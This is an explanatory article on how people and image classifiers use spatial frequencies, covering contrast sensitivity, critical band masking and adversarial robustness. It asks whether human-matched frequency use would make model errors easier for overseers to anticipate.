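# Whether matching human spatial frequency sensitivity makes model errors easier for people to anticipate

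## What is spatial frequency, and why might it bear on foreseeing a model's mistakes?

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit into a given distance across an image. Gradual changes in brightness, such as from a hillside to the sky above it, have low spatial frequency, while fine detail such as fur, gravel and small print has high spatial frequency. Vision scientists have long used the measure to describe what human eyes can resolve, and machine-learning researchers now also use it to describe what image-recognition models rely on. Models use coarse and fine detail differently from people, and several research groups have tried to narrow the difference, for example by blurring a model's input or changing its training. Frequency matching is any change to a model or its input meant to make the model use spatial frequencies more as people do. If frequency matching also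 made a model's mistakes easier to foresee, it would help the people who oversee the model.

### Gratings and contrast

Researchers measure vision with gratings, patterns of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly as a sine wave. Otto Schade, an engineer at the electronics company RCA, introduced them to vision research in 1956, according to the National Research Council's *Emergent Techniques for Assessment of Visual Performance* (1985). The textbook chapter *Transform domain* (2025) gives the brightness of a grating at the point (x, y) as

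$$I(x,y) = M\big(1 + A\sin(2\pi(f_x x + f_y y) + \phi)\big)$$

M is the mean brightness and A is the contrast. f_x and f_y are the numbers of cycles per unit of distance, horizontally and vertically, and together they determine how fine the stripes are and which way they run. If f_y is zero, the stripes are vertical. Changing the phase φ shifts the whole pattern sideways.

The contrast of a grating is the difference between its highest and lowest brightness, divided by their sum. The highest brightness is M(1 + A) and the lowest is M(1 − A), so the contrast equals A. At a contrast of 0 the grating is uniform grey, and at 1 its darkest points are black. The minimum contrast a person needs to detect a grating depends on its frequency, and the contrast sensitivity function plots the inverse of that minimum for each frequency.

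### Images as sums of gratings

Gratings look nothing like photographs, but enough of them added together will produce any photograph:

$$I(x,y) = M + \sum_k a_k \sin\big(2\pi(u_k x + v_k y) + \phi_k\big)$$

Each term is one grating with frequency (u_k, v_k), amplitude (strength) a_k and phase φ_k. The Fourier transform computes these amplitudes and phases from an image, and the inverse transform adds the gratings together to recover the original image.

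Stripes running across a whole picture can add up to something small and sharp. *Transform domain* shows this with a single bright line down the middle of an image 129 columns wide. Every grating in the sum has a bright stripe at the middle column. Everywhere else, the bright stripes of some gratings fall on the dark stripes of others and cancel. The first four gratings give only a broad smear, but by the 64th the line is sharp. Sharp edges therefore need high frequencies. Pixels limit how high the frequencies in a digital picture can go, because one cycle takes at least two pixels. A picture 224 pixels wide, a common input size for image-recognition models, can hold at most 112 cycles from side to side.

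The National Research Council noted that people can still recognise an object after considerable distortion of its amplitudes, but that a small distortion of the phases makes the picture unrecognisable. The kind of filter described next does not change the phases.

### What a filter keeps and loses

A spatial-frequency filter multiplies the amplitude of each grating by a factor that depends on its frequency, and the inverse transform then rebuilds the picture. A low-pass filter keeps low frequencies and weakens high ones. Blurring does this, and so does shrinking a picture to fewer pixels and enlarging it again. A high-pass filter does the reverse. The change from kept to lost is usually gradual. Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020), in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, used a low-pass factor of

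$$\frac{1}{1 + (f/f_c)^4}$$

where f_c is the cut-off frequency. A grating at the cut-off keeps half its amplitude, one at half that frequency keeps about 94 per cent, and one at twice the cut-off keeps about 6 per cent.

The scenes in their experiment included city streets. A low-pass version of a street photograph keeps the layout, with a pale patch of sky, dark masses on either side and a strip of road between them. A parked car becomes a lump, and window frames, shop signs and overhead wires disappear. The high-pass version keeps the outlines of the windows, the kerb and perhaps the lettering on the signs, but loses the broad differences in brightness, so sky and wall become the same middle grey with a thin contour between them.

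Any finding that people or models "use" high frequencies depends on where the experimenter put the filter's cut-off, how steep it was and what happened to the contrast. Perfetto and colleagues showed 21 students photographs of six kinds of scene, each for 53 milliseconds before a noise pattern replaced it, and asked which kind it was. The students named 89.4 per cent of the unfiltered scenes correctly. With simple filtering, they scored 48.6 per cent on low-pass pictures and 17.3 per cent on high-pass ones, about what they would have scored by guessing. But photographs hold most of their contrast at low frequencies, so the high-pass pictures were also much fainter. When the experimenters equalised the contrast, the scores were 52.3 and 53.9 per cent, with no significant difference between them. With an abrupt cut-off, people did better on the low-pass pictures. With a gradual Gaussian filter,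 the ordinary blur of photo-editing software, they did better on the high-pass ones, though a Gaussian high-pass filter lets some low frequencies through.

### Units

Two units of spatial frequency are in common use. Cycles per image counts the light-dark cycles from one side of the picture to the other. Cycles per degree counts the cycles within one degree of visual angle, the angle that something fills at the eye. (At a distance of 57 centimetres, one centimetre on a screen fills about one degree.) To convert, divide by the width of the picture in degrees:

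$$\text{cycles per degree} = \frac{\text{cycles per image}}{\text{width in degrees}}$$

A picture 3 degrees wide with 30 cycles across it has 30 / 3 = 10 cycles per degree. If the viewer moves back to twice the distance, the picture fills about 1.5 degrees and the same 30 cycles become 20 cycles per degree.

The pixels have not changed, though, and a model receives only pixels. Only cycles per image applies to a model directly, while human eyesight depends on cycles per degree. Anyone matching the two therefore has to decide how large the picture looks to the person, and this size varies a great deal between experiments. Pictures were 3 degrees wide in the human data behind *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), 6 degrees wide in *Impact of glaucoma on the spatial frequency processing of scenes*, and about 39 degrees wide in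 the experiment with street scenes. At those widths, detail at 12 cycles per image comes to 4, 2 and 0.3 cycles per degree respectively.

An octave is a doubling of frequency, so 7 to 14 cycles per image is one octave and 7 to 28 is two. Because an octave is a ratio, it is the same in either unit. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) divided the frequency range of a 224-pixel picture into seven bands centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image, each one octave above the last. They used these bands to find an observer's channel, the band of spatial frequencies the observer relies on for a task.

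### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. Its input is three colour values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. It returns a probability for every label it has learned from a large collection of labelled photographs, and its answer is the most probable label. Many classifiers have learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. Few people could keep 1,000 categories in mind during an experiment, so Subramanian and colleagues compared people and models on 16 broad ones, such as bear, chair and truck. To get a model's answer, they averaged its probabilities over the narrow labels within each broad category and chose the category with the highest average.

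An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture that someone has computed to make a classifier get it wrong. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) states two conditions for a perturbation δ added to a picture x whose correct label is c*:

$$\arg\max_{c'} p(c' \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

In words, the correct label must no longer have the highest probability, and the size of the change must not exceed a limit, epsilon (ε).

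The subscript p specifies how the size of a change is measured. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets every number move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change but not how the attacker distributes it. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses both kinds of limit on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels: 3/255 in l-infinity and 5 in l2. Moving all 150,528 numbers in such a picture by 3/255 produces an l2 size of about 4.6, close to the limit of 5. But the l2 limit also lets an attacker change 25 of the numbers from 0 to 1 and leave the rest untouched, which the l-infinity limit forbids.

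Changes this small can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a classifier's score for a label were a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture. The worst perturbation within an l-infinity limit of ε moves each number by ε in the more damaging direction, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives. If the weights averaged 0.01 in size and ε were 8/255, changing one number would typically move the score by about 0.0003, and changing all of them would move it by about 47. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they behave roughly like a weighted sum over small distances, and attackers recompute the weights for each picture.

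Adversarial robustness is a model's accuracy on images altered by perturbations of a stated size. A robustness figure means little without the norm used to measure the perturbations and the limit on their size. The measured accuracy is also an upper bound, because nobody can try every perturbation within the limit and a stronger attack may later be found. A perturbation is a pattern of light and dark, so the Fourier transform can break it into gratings, like any other image, and show which spatial frequencies it contains.

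### From frequency matching to foresight

The case for expecting frequency matching to help an overseer is a chain of three claims:

1. Frequency matching makes a model fail on the images on which people fail.
2. People expect a machine to fail where they would fail themselves.
3. The failures of a frequency-matched model are therefore easier for people to anticipate.

Experiments directly support the idea that matching human spatial frequency sensitivity changes where a model fails. Wolff and colleagues blurred test pictures before passing them to existing models, which raised error consistency for almost all of the models. Error consistency is the agreement between two observers on which images they get right and wrong, corrected for chance. Their best-aligned model lost some accuracy. Error consistency does not depend on which wrong label each observer gives, so a model and a person who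 both fail on a photograph of a dog count as agreeing even if one answers "cat" and the other "bear".

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people who have no explanation of an AI system's decisions expect it to decide much as they would. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) makes the testable prediction that people should assume a classifier is right about the pictures they find easy themselves. People make similar assumptions outside vision. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI, and treat a failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence about the system's overall performance, which it may not be. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted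 the choices of the language model GPT-4o and, on average, overestimated how closely those choices would match human ones.

Even if both claims hold, the conclusion also depends on people being able to tell where they themselves would fail. Someone who finds a picture murky may well expect the model to struggle with it too, but someone who confidently misreads it will expect the model to get it right. If the model then makes the same mistake, that person has correctly predicted its answer without foreseeing that it would be wrong.

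A separate claim is that frequency matching makes a model less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The argument is that some perturbations work through frequencies that people barely use, so a model that ignored those frequencies would be immune to that part of the attack. Subramanian and colleagues suggest on similar grounds that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. However, an attacker who knows about the change could compute a new perturbation within the remaining frequencies. The robustness claim does not depend on the argument about foresight, because it does not involve what people expect of the model.

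### Anticipating an error and catching one

Anticipating an error means predicting, before seeing the model's output, that the model will fail on an image or which wrong label it will give, while catching an error means noticing that an output is wrong after seeing it. Writers on oversight often use the terms interchangeably. For example, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, describe their results as help with "catching AI errors", although participants had to predict which of two labels a classifier had given.

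In that experiment, the classifier labelled a picture of an accordion as a vacuum cleaner. Hardly anyone would anticipate that mistake, but anyone who knows what an accordion looks like would catch it as soon as the label appeared. An overseer who can anticipate errors can keep certain pictures away from the model, or send them to a human reviewer in advance, whereas catching errors requires checking the outputs one by one. Human-like mistakes could be easier to anticipate but harder to catch. A person may suspect that a blurred photograph of a small dog will give a model trouble, but if the dog looks like a cat to that person too, they will accept the answer "cat".

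## Which spatial frequencies do people rely on?

The spatial frequencies people rely on depend on the task. People can detect faint gratings from less than 1 cycle per degree to more than 30, but to recognise a letter or an object they rely on a much narrower band, called the channel, which is about one to two octaves wide. A model can be matched to either the contrast sensitivity function, which describes detection, or the channel, which describes recognition.

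### The contrast sensitivity function

Each point on the curve comes from a separate measurement with a grating of one frequency. In *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, Campbell and Robson (1968) showed stripes that came and went on a cathode-ray screen every two seconds while the average brightness stayed constant. The observer adjusted the contrast by hand until the stripes were barely visible, and the threshold was the average of five or ten of these settings. Campbell and Robson were the only observers. Someone who can just see a grating at a contrast of 0.005 has a sensitivity of 1/0.005, or 200, at that frequency.

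With a screen that filled 2 degrees of the visual field, sensitivity was highest at 4 cycles per degree and fell on both sides, a shape known as band-pass. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human*, put the usual peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree. They attribute the fall at high frequencies to the optics of the eye and the fall at low frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress each other's responses. This suppression reduces the effect of gradual changes in brightness, which helps people recognise objects under uneven lighting.

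The contrast sensitivity curve changes with viewing conditions. When Campbell and Robson enlarged the field from 2 to 10 degrees, sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree rose substantially. Gratings are harder to see when fewer than four cycles are visible, and a 2-degree field holds only two cycles of a grating at 1 cycle per degree. In very dim light, the whole curve dropped and shifted towards lower frequencies.

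In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted one formula to 18 sets of measurements. It predicts sensitivity from spatial frequency, flicker rate, brightness, colour, and the pattern's area and eccentricity (its angle from the point of gaze). Its error is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5 on the usual scale for contrast. The researchers could not build the formula by multiplying a curve for spatial frequency by one for flicker rate, because the effect of each depends on the other. The curve's shape also depends on colour, and is low-pass for gratings that vary in colour but not in brightness. Anyone giving a model a human sensitivity curve therefore has to choose a value for every variable except spatial frequency.

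The contrast sensitivity function also describes only patterns at the threshold of visibility. Well above threshold, a given contrast looks about the same to people at every spatial frequency, a property called contrast constancy. Cai and colleagues therefore criticise earlier researchers for using the function to describe clearly visible patterns too. Much of what matters in an ordinary photograph is well above threshold, so a filter shaped like the function would weaken some fine detail that a person sees at nearly full strength.

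### How viewing time changes the curve

Wolff and colleagues compared their models' answers with those of people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They argue that human contrast sensitivity is close to low-pass at such short exposures, which would explain why blurring a model's input makes its errors more human-like. They based the human sensitivity curve on measurements by Kelly (1979).

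Kelly stabilised gratings on the retina, so that eye movements could not shift the image, and then moved the gratings at chosen speeds. A moving grating makes each point on the retina flicker at a rate of

$$\text{temporal frequency} = \text{spatial frequency} \times \text{velocity}$$

A grating of 4 cycles per degree that drifts at 2 degrees per second flickers 8 times per second. At higher velocities, the sensitivity curve kept its shape but moved towards lower spatial frequencies. Wolff and colleagues treat a short exposure as equivalent to a high temporal frequency. They say that at very high temporal frequencies the peak moves so far down that the band-pass curve becomes low-pass.

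This is an inference about viewing time, because Kelly varied motion and flicker, not exposure. Kelly's data are also disputed. Kelly found that stabilised and ordinary viewing gave the same curve at the slow speeds of natural eye drift, but Ashraf and colleagues left Kelly's measurements out of castleCSF because they differed too much from comparable measurements made without stabilisation. When Wolff and colleagues compared the human curve with a Gaussian blur, they weighted the squared mismatch at each frequency by 1/f², roughly the power of photographs at that frequency, so a mismatch at 1 cycle per degree counted 16 times as much as an equal one at 4.

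In *Sustained and transient mechanisms in human vision*, Legge (1978) varied how long people viewed gratings. For gratings below 1.5 cycles per degree, looking for longer than 100 milliseconds did not lower the threshold. For finer gratings, the threshold kept falling until about 1,000 milliseconds. Cutting the exposure to 200 milliseconds therefore reduces people's sensitivity to fine stripes but barely affects their sensitivity to coarse ones. This supports the direction of the change that Wolff and colleagues assume, but it does not establish that the drop in sensitivity at low frequencies disappears. The sensitivity of an overseer who can study a picture for several seconds is closer to the ordinary band-pass curve than to the one for brief exposures.

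### Evidence for parallel channels

A single curve might suggest a single filter in the visual system. Campbell and Robson tested this with square-wave gratings, whose stripes have sharp edges. A square wave of contrast m is a sum of sine waves:

$$\frac{4m}{\pi}\left[\sin(2\pi f x) + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin(2\pi\, 3f x) + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin(2\pi\, 5f x) + \dots\right]$$

The first term, the fundamental, is 4/π (about 1.27) times as strong as a sine-wave grating of the same contrast. If people detect the square wave through its fundamental alone, they should be 1.27 times as sensitive to it as to the sine wave. For one observer, the measured ratio averaged 1.28 over frequencies from 1 to 35 cycles per degree. The ratio exceeded the prediction only for gratings below about 0.8 cycles per degree, where the eye is much more sensitive to the frequency of the third harmonic (the second term) than to that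 of the fundamental.

They then raised the contrast until an observer could tell the sharp-edged stripes from the smooth ones. This happened when the third harmonic reached the contrast at which it would have been visible alone. At 8 cycles per degree, that required about 40 times the contrast needed to detect the grating.

Campbell and Robson proposed that vision has many filters working in parallel, each tuned to its own band of frequencies, and that the contrast sensitivity function is the outer envelope of all of them. A single broad filter, followed by a detector that responds to the highest peak in its output, would not produce their results. Under that model, the ratio should dip at around 2 cycles per degree and then climb steeply at frequencies below 1, but they saw little sign of the dip, and the climb was slower. They could not determine the width of the filters precisely, but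 their data suggested that each responds weakly to frequencies three times higher or lower than its best one.

Later experimenters measured the widths by placing a second, stronger grating, called a mask, over the one to be detected. Legge found that for gratings of 3, 6 and 12 cycles per degree, the mask interfered most when it had the same frequency as the grating. *Seeing Objects in Motion* reports an experiment with drifting gratings in which a mask of very different frequency had little or no effect. Estimates of the width for grating detection range from one to two octaves.

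### Critical band masking

Detecting a grating only requires telling a pattern from a blank screen, whereas reading requires sorting each shape into one of many learned categories, so reading may not use the channels that detect gratings. Solomon and Pelli (1994) tested whether it does in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*. They used critical band masking, which Harvey Fletcher had developed around 1940 to find the filters through which people hear tones. The method assumes that noise interferes with a task only if it passes through the filter the listener or viewer is using.

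For letters, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Measure the lowest contrast at which a person can name letters without noise.
2. Add low-pass noise, a random pattern with no frequencies above a cut-off, and measure the threshold again.
3. Raise the cut-off in steps. The threshold climbs when the added noise falls inside the person's channel and stays level when it falls outside.
4. Repeat with high-pass noise, lowering the cut-off in steps.

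The threshold curve gives the shape of the channel. Let E be the threshold energy of the letter (proportional to contrast squared), N the noise power at each frequency and G(f) the proportion of that power that the channel lets through. If noise in different bands adds up, then for a cut-off f_c

$$E(f_c) = E_0 + kN\int_0^{f_c} G(f)\,df, \qquad \frac{dE}{df_c} = kN\,G(f_c)$$

where E_0 is the threshold without noise and k is a constant. The steepness of the curve at each cut-off is thus proportional to the channel's sensitivity there. Solomon and Pelli checked the assumption by combining two noises that shared no frequencies, and found that their effects on threshold energy nearly added, according to Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026), in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*. A simpler version of the method, which Subramanian and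 colleagues used in 2023, adds noise to one octave at a time and records how much noise it takes to bring accuracy down to 50 per cent.

Solomon and Pelli found that the filter for identifying letters was identical to the one for detecting gratings. In 2002, Najib Majaj, Denis Pelli and colleagues extended the work to many fonts, alphabets and letter sizes, and measured a filter width of 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves. For photographs of objects, the same method gives 1 to 1.5 octaves, depending on how the width is calculated.

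Earlier studies reviewed by Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002) in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision* generally put the centre of the letter channel between 1 and 3 cycles per letter. The centre also depends on the size of the letter. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* (1997) covers four typefaces and scripts, including Chinese, at sizes from 0.07 to 10 degrees. It measures fineness by line frequency, the number of lines a ruler laid across the letter would cross, divided by the letter's size. The channel's frequency grew only as the 2/3 power of line frequency. When a letter is enlarged ten times, its line frequency falls by a factor of 10, but the channel's frequency falls by a factor of only 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. People therefore use about 2.2 times as many cycles per letter for the larger letter, and so rely more on its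 edges.

There is preliminary evidence that the human channel works the same way for pictures as for letters. If it does, it is not fixed in either cycles per image or cycles per degree, so a filter that matched a model to someone viewing a thumbnail would be wrong for the same person viewing the picture full screen.

### Why the channel is narrow

Oruc and Landy point out in *Letter identification* that every frequency band contains enough information to identify letters. An ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of everything in the picture, would combine all the bands and so need less contrast than people do. Solomon and Pelli's ideal observer relied most on low frequencies, whereas people's sensitivity to noise fell at the low end. Solomon and Pelli attributed this fall to a limit of human vision, since nothing in the letters accounts for it.

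Chung and colleagues proposed a model that needs no special mechanism for letters. The contrast sensitivity function determines how well a person sees each frequency, the letter determines how useful each frequency is, and together they determine which band people use. This explains why the band shifts with letter size when letters are fairly small. For large letters, both factors stop changing with size, so the model predicts a constant number of cycles per letter. But Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*, found that the number kept rising.

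### Filtering and masking give different answers

Experimenters can also look for the useful frequencies by removing some from the picture, which gives different results from covering them with noise. Hall and colleagues compared the methods in the same three people, all of them authors. The observers named ten different letters, and the experimenters lowered the contrast after two correct answers and raised it after a mistake. The letters were either filtered, filtered and shown in white noise (noise of all frequencies), or left whole and shown in filtered noise. The sizes in the table are about 1.3 and 5.3 degrees of visual angle.

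| Method | Centre for 1.3° letters (cycles per letter) | Centre for 5.3° letters (cycles per letter) | Average width (octaves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered letters, no noise | 2.6 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Filtered letters in white noise | 2.2 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Whole letters in filtered noise | 3.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The estimated width nearly triples from the first row to the last. Hall and colleagues suggest that people switch channels when the usual one is noisy, to a higher one in low-pass noise and a lower one in high-pass noise, which makes the band appear wider than it is. Researchers disagree about how often people switch. Majaj and colleagues found that people kept using the same channel in noise even when another would have worked better, while Oruç and Landy later found that people do switch under some conditions.

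The jump to 10.5 cycles for large letters in white noise is probably an artifact of how the noise was made. The experimenters built it from small squares and enlarged the squares along with the letters. The larger squares contained a lot of low-frequency noise, which hid the coarse parts of the letters but left the edges visible.

Young and Smithson, in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel*, cite Majaj and colleagues' finding that when a filter left only some frequencies in a letter, the channel moved part of the way towards them. Filtering therefore tests which frequencies are enough for people to recognize letters, whereas adding noise tests which ones they use when all are present. Kwon and Legge (2013), in *Higher-contrast requirements for recognizing low-pass–filtered letters*, report that people still name 80 per cent of letters correctly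 through a low-pass filter with a cutoff of 0.9 cycles per letter, which is below the usual channel, though they need more contrast to do it.

Comparisons between people and models are therefore reliable only when both have taken the same test. Even if people tolerate blur better than a model does, their channel may not lie at low frequencies.

### Two targets for a model

The contrast sensitivity function differs from the recognition channel, even though Solomon and Pelli found that one filter serves both letters and gratings. The function is the envelope of many filters, and recognition at a given size uses only a narrow part of the range they cover. For the 5.3-degree letters in Hall and colleagues' experiment, 6 cycles per letter is about 1.1 cycles per degree, well below the function's peak.

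Brain recordings also suggest that the brain can respond to a frequency without relying on it. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues scanned ten people while they looked at noise and at noisy pictures of objects. Noise alone produced a response over a band about 2 octaves wide in the first visual area of the cortex, and about 5 octaves wide in ventral temporal cortex, a later area involved in recognising objects. But when the researchers used a computer to identify the pictures from the brain responses, only noise within a band about 2 octaves wide interfered, in both early and late areas.

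The two targets require different changes to a model. Matching the contrast sensitivity function means weakening some frequencies in the input, but the model can still rely on anything that remains. Matching the channel means that noise outside a band of one or two octaves should hardly affect the model's answers, even though the noise is still in the picture. Wolff and colleagues explain the benefit of blurring by the contrast sensitivity function, while in 2023 Subramanian and colleagues recommended narrowing the model's channel. Blurring can only partly narrow the channel to match the human one, because it removes high frequencies and the human channel also falls off at low ones.

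### Coarse before fine

The frequencies people use also change during a single look. Philippe Schyns and Aude Oliva showed in 1994 that people process low frequencies first. They used hybrid pictures, which combine the coarse structure of one scene with the fine detail of another. People tended to match the hybrid to the coarse scene after a very brief exposure, and to the fine scene after a longer one. Legge's thresholds fit this order, since coarse gratings reached full visibility within a tenth of a second and fine ones took up to a second.

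However, the coarse-to-fine order is not strict, and fine detail is available early if it has enough contrast. Perfetto and colleagues showed observers each picture for only 53 milliseconds, and the observers did as well on high-pass scenes as on low-pass scenes of equal contrast.

Viewing time affects which human errors a model imitates. The people in Wolff and colleagues' comparison had 200 milliseconds per picture, while those in the 2023 masking experiment had unlimited time. A model matched to the first group might fail on pictures that an overseer with more time finds easy.

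### How far people differ

In 2023, Subramanian and colleagues found such small differences between their 14 observers that they averaged the results into one human channel. But all 14 had normal or corrected eyesight, and the researchers had excluded anyone who scored below 50 per cent without noise. Many of the classic measurements each come from two or three people, often the experimenters.

Contrast sensitivity varies much more across the population. It declines with age, mainly because the lens becomes less transparent and the pupil opens less in dim light, but also because of changes in the nervous system. It is lower at short viewing distances, where the eye focuses less accurately, and higher with two eyes than with one. Ashraf and colleagues give the rule for combining the eyes as

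$$S_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{S_{\text{left}}^2 + S_{\text{right}}^2}$$

so a person with two equally good eyes is about 1.4 times as sensitive with both open. castleCSF is a model of an average observer, and averages can hide differences in shape. Oh, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in human optics explain idiosyncratic patterns in the red-green spatial contrast*, found individual patterns in sensitivity to red-green gratings and traced them to the optics of each person's eyes.

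Eyesight can also affect the recognition channel. Imperfections in the eye's optics filter the image before it reaches the retina, and Young and Smithson found that they shift the frequencies people use to identify letters. In amblyopia, or lazy eye, the difference arises after the optics. Chung, Levi and colleagues (2002) note in *Spatial frequency properties of letter identification in amblyopia* that when the condition accompanies a squint, vision closely resembles normal peripheral vision. A model matched to the average of young, well-sighted volunteers may therefore be a poor match for a 65-year-old who reviews its output at arm's length.

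## Which spatial frequencies do models rely on, and how far is that from people?

Image classifiers rely on a much wider band of spatial frequencies than people do. In an experiment that gave both the same masking test, noise disrupted human object recognition only within a band about one octave wide, but disrupted the networks across two to six octaves. In tests with gratings, some networks have a contrast sensitivity curve shaped like the human one, but many do not. The masking results come from models released in 2023 or earlier. The 2026 measurements of multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, use other tests.

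### Masking noise in people and networks

Subramanian and colleagues ran the masking experiment in 2023 on 14 people and 76 networks. They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to grey and reduced their contrast to 20 per cent so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white. They then left each picture without noise or added noise in one of seven octave-wide bands, with a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16. The networks and the people, who took part online, sorted the same pictures into the 16 broad categories.

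For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that brought accuracy down to 50 per cent and turned it into a score from 0 to 4. A score of 4 means that the weakest noise was enough, and 0 means that even the strongest was not. They then fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve to the seven scores:

$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here x is the number of the band, from 0 for 1.75 cycles per image to 6 for 112. The fitted values of A, μ and σ describe the channel:

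$$\text{centre} = 1.75 \times 2^{\mu}, \qquad \text{width} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}, \qquad \text{peak sensitivity} = 2^{A-4}$$

For people, μ was 4.50 and σ was 0.42, which gives a channel centred at 39.6 cycles per image and 1.0 octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Every network had a wider channel, ranging from 2.30 octaves for ViT-B, a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches), to 5.98 octaves for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network.

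The networks' channels are centred at roughly the same spatial frequency as the human channel. In the fits in Subramanian and colleagues' supplement, the centres range from about 24 to 56 cycles per image. An ordinary ResNet-50's channel is centred at 39, almost exactly where the human channel is, but it is 4.0 octaves wide. According to the fitted curves, noise at either 14 or 112 cycles per image cuts ResNet-50's accuracy to 50 per cent at a standard deviation of about 0.06, whereas people stay above 50 per cent in both bands even at 0.16.

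Imitating the early visual system does not necessarily narrow the channel. VOneNet, one of the 76 networks, is a ResNet-50 with a first stage tuned like the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input. Its channel was 4.2 octaves wide.

The existence of the gap is more certain than its size. The fitted human curve has a height of about 2 at the 28- and 56-cycle bands and almost 0 at the other five, so its width depends on two points. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the average width was 1.43 ± 0.54 octaves. The supplement is also inconsistent with the main text at both ends of the network range. Its parameters for ViT-B give a width of 3.5 octaves, while the main text reports 2.30. It also lists the ResNet-50 with the 5.98-octave channel among the networks that were too inaccurate on low-contrast grey pictures to test. Even so, the narrowest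 network fit in the supplement is 2.3 octaves wide, 1.6 times the average of the individual human fits.

### Links with shape bias and adversarial robustness

Subramanian and colleagues also examined whether the channel is related to shape bias, the share of shape-or-texture decisions made by shape when the two cues conflict. A typical test picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People have a shape bias of 0.99. Most of the networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2, although vision transformers and some very large convolutional networks scored higher. Networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Width alone explained 29 per cent of the variance in shape bias between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51 per cent.

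Across all 76 networks, the width of the channel did not predict adversarial robustness. The researchers attacked each network with projected gradient descent, which uses the network's own weights to build up a perturbation in small steps. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 in the l-infinity norm (about 25/255), roughly six times the more common limit of 4/255.

Subramanian and colleagues found a relationship between channel properties and robustness when they separately analysed networks trained on pictures containing adversarial perturbations, a method called adversarial training. In these networks, all ResNet-50s, the three channel properties explained 66 per cent of the variance in robustness, and networks with wider channels were more robust. Because the networks differed only in the size of the training perturbations, Subramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training widens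 the channel, moving it further from the human width. The fits in the supplement suggest that the widening is uneven. The channel is 4.5 octaves wide without adversarial training, 3.9 with fairly small perturbations and 6.4 with the largest listed.

This result conflicts with the researchers' suggestion that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. Networks without adversarial training give the suggestion some support, since those with narrower channels tended to be more robust, but most of them had little robustness to begin with. Adversarial training may make a network robust in some other way and widen the channel as a side effect, in which case narrowing the channel could still help. The correlations cannot show whether this is so. They also depend on the strength of the attack. At the weaker limit of 4/255, the correlation among adversarially trained networks disappeared,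 because even light adversarial training was enough to withstand the attack. Resolving this requires experiments that separate frequency use from robustness, as *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) sets out to do.

### The contrast sensitivity of networks

An image classifier cannot report whether a grating is visible, as a person can, so researchers have to decide what counts as detection, and they have used different criteria.

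Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2021), in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, worked with networks that take in a picture and produce another picture. For such a network, sensitivity can be the proportion of a faint grating's contrast that reaches the output:

$$\text{CSF}(f) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}(f)}{\sigma_{\text{in}}(f)}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the grating's brightness. They trained small networks to undo the blur of the eye's optics and the noise of its light receptors. The networks developed human-like curves for brightness, colour and changes over time, and the best one had an error of 11 per cent of the maximum sensitivity. Other training tasks, such as reproducing a picture after compressing it, did not produce human-like curves. Some deeper networks were better at restoring the pictures but had less human curves. The gratings passed through a simulated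 human eye before they reached the network, so the measured curve belongs to the eye and the network together.

Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) measured contrast sensitivity in more than 200 pretrained networks by adding a small classifier to each and training it to compare contrasts. Li and colleagues cite an early version of this work as evidence that networks trained to classify images can develop a contrast sensitivity function too. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) say that the human-like curves were more prominent in networks trained for low-level tasks. Cai and colleagues object that the result may reflect what the added classifier learned about comparing contrasts as much as it reflects the original network.

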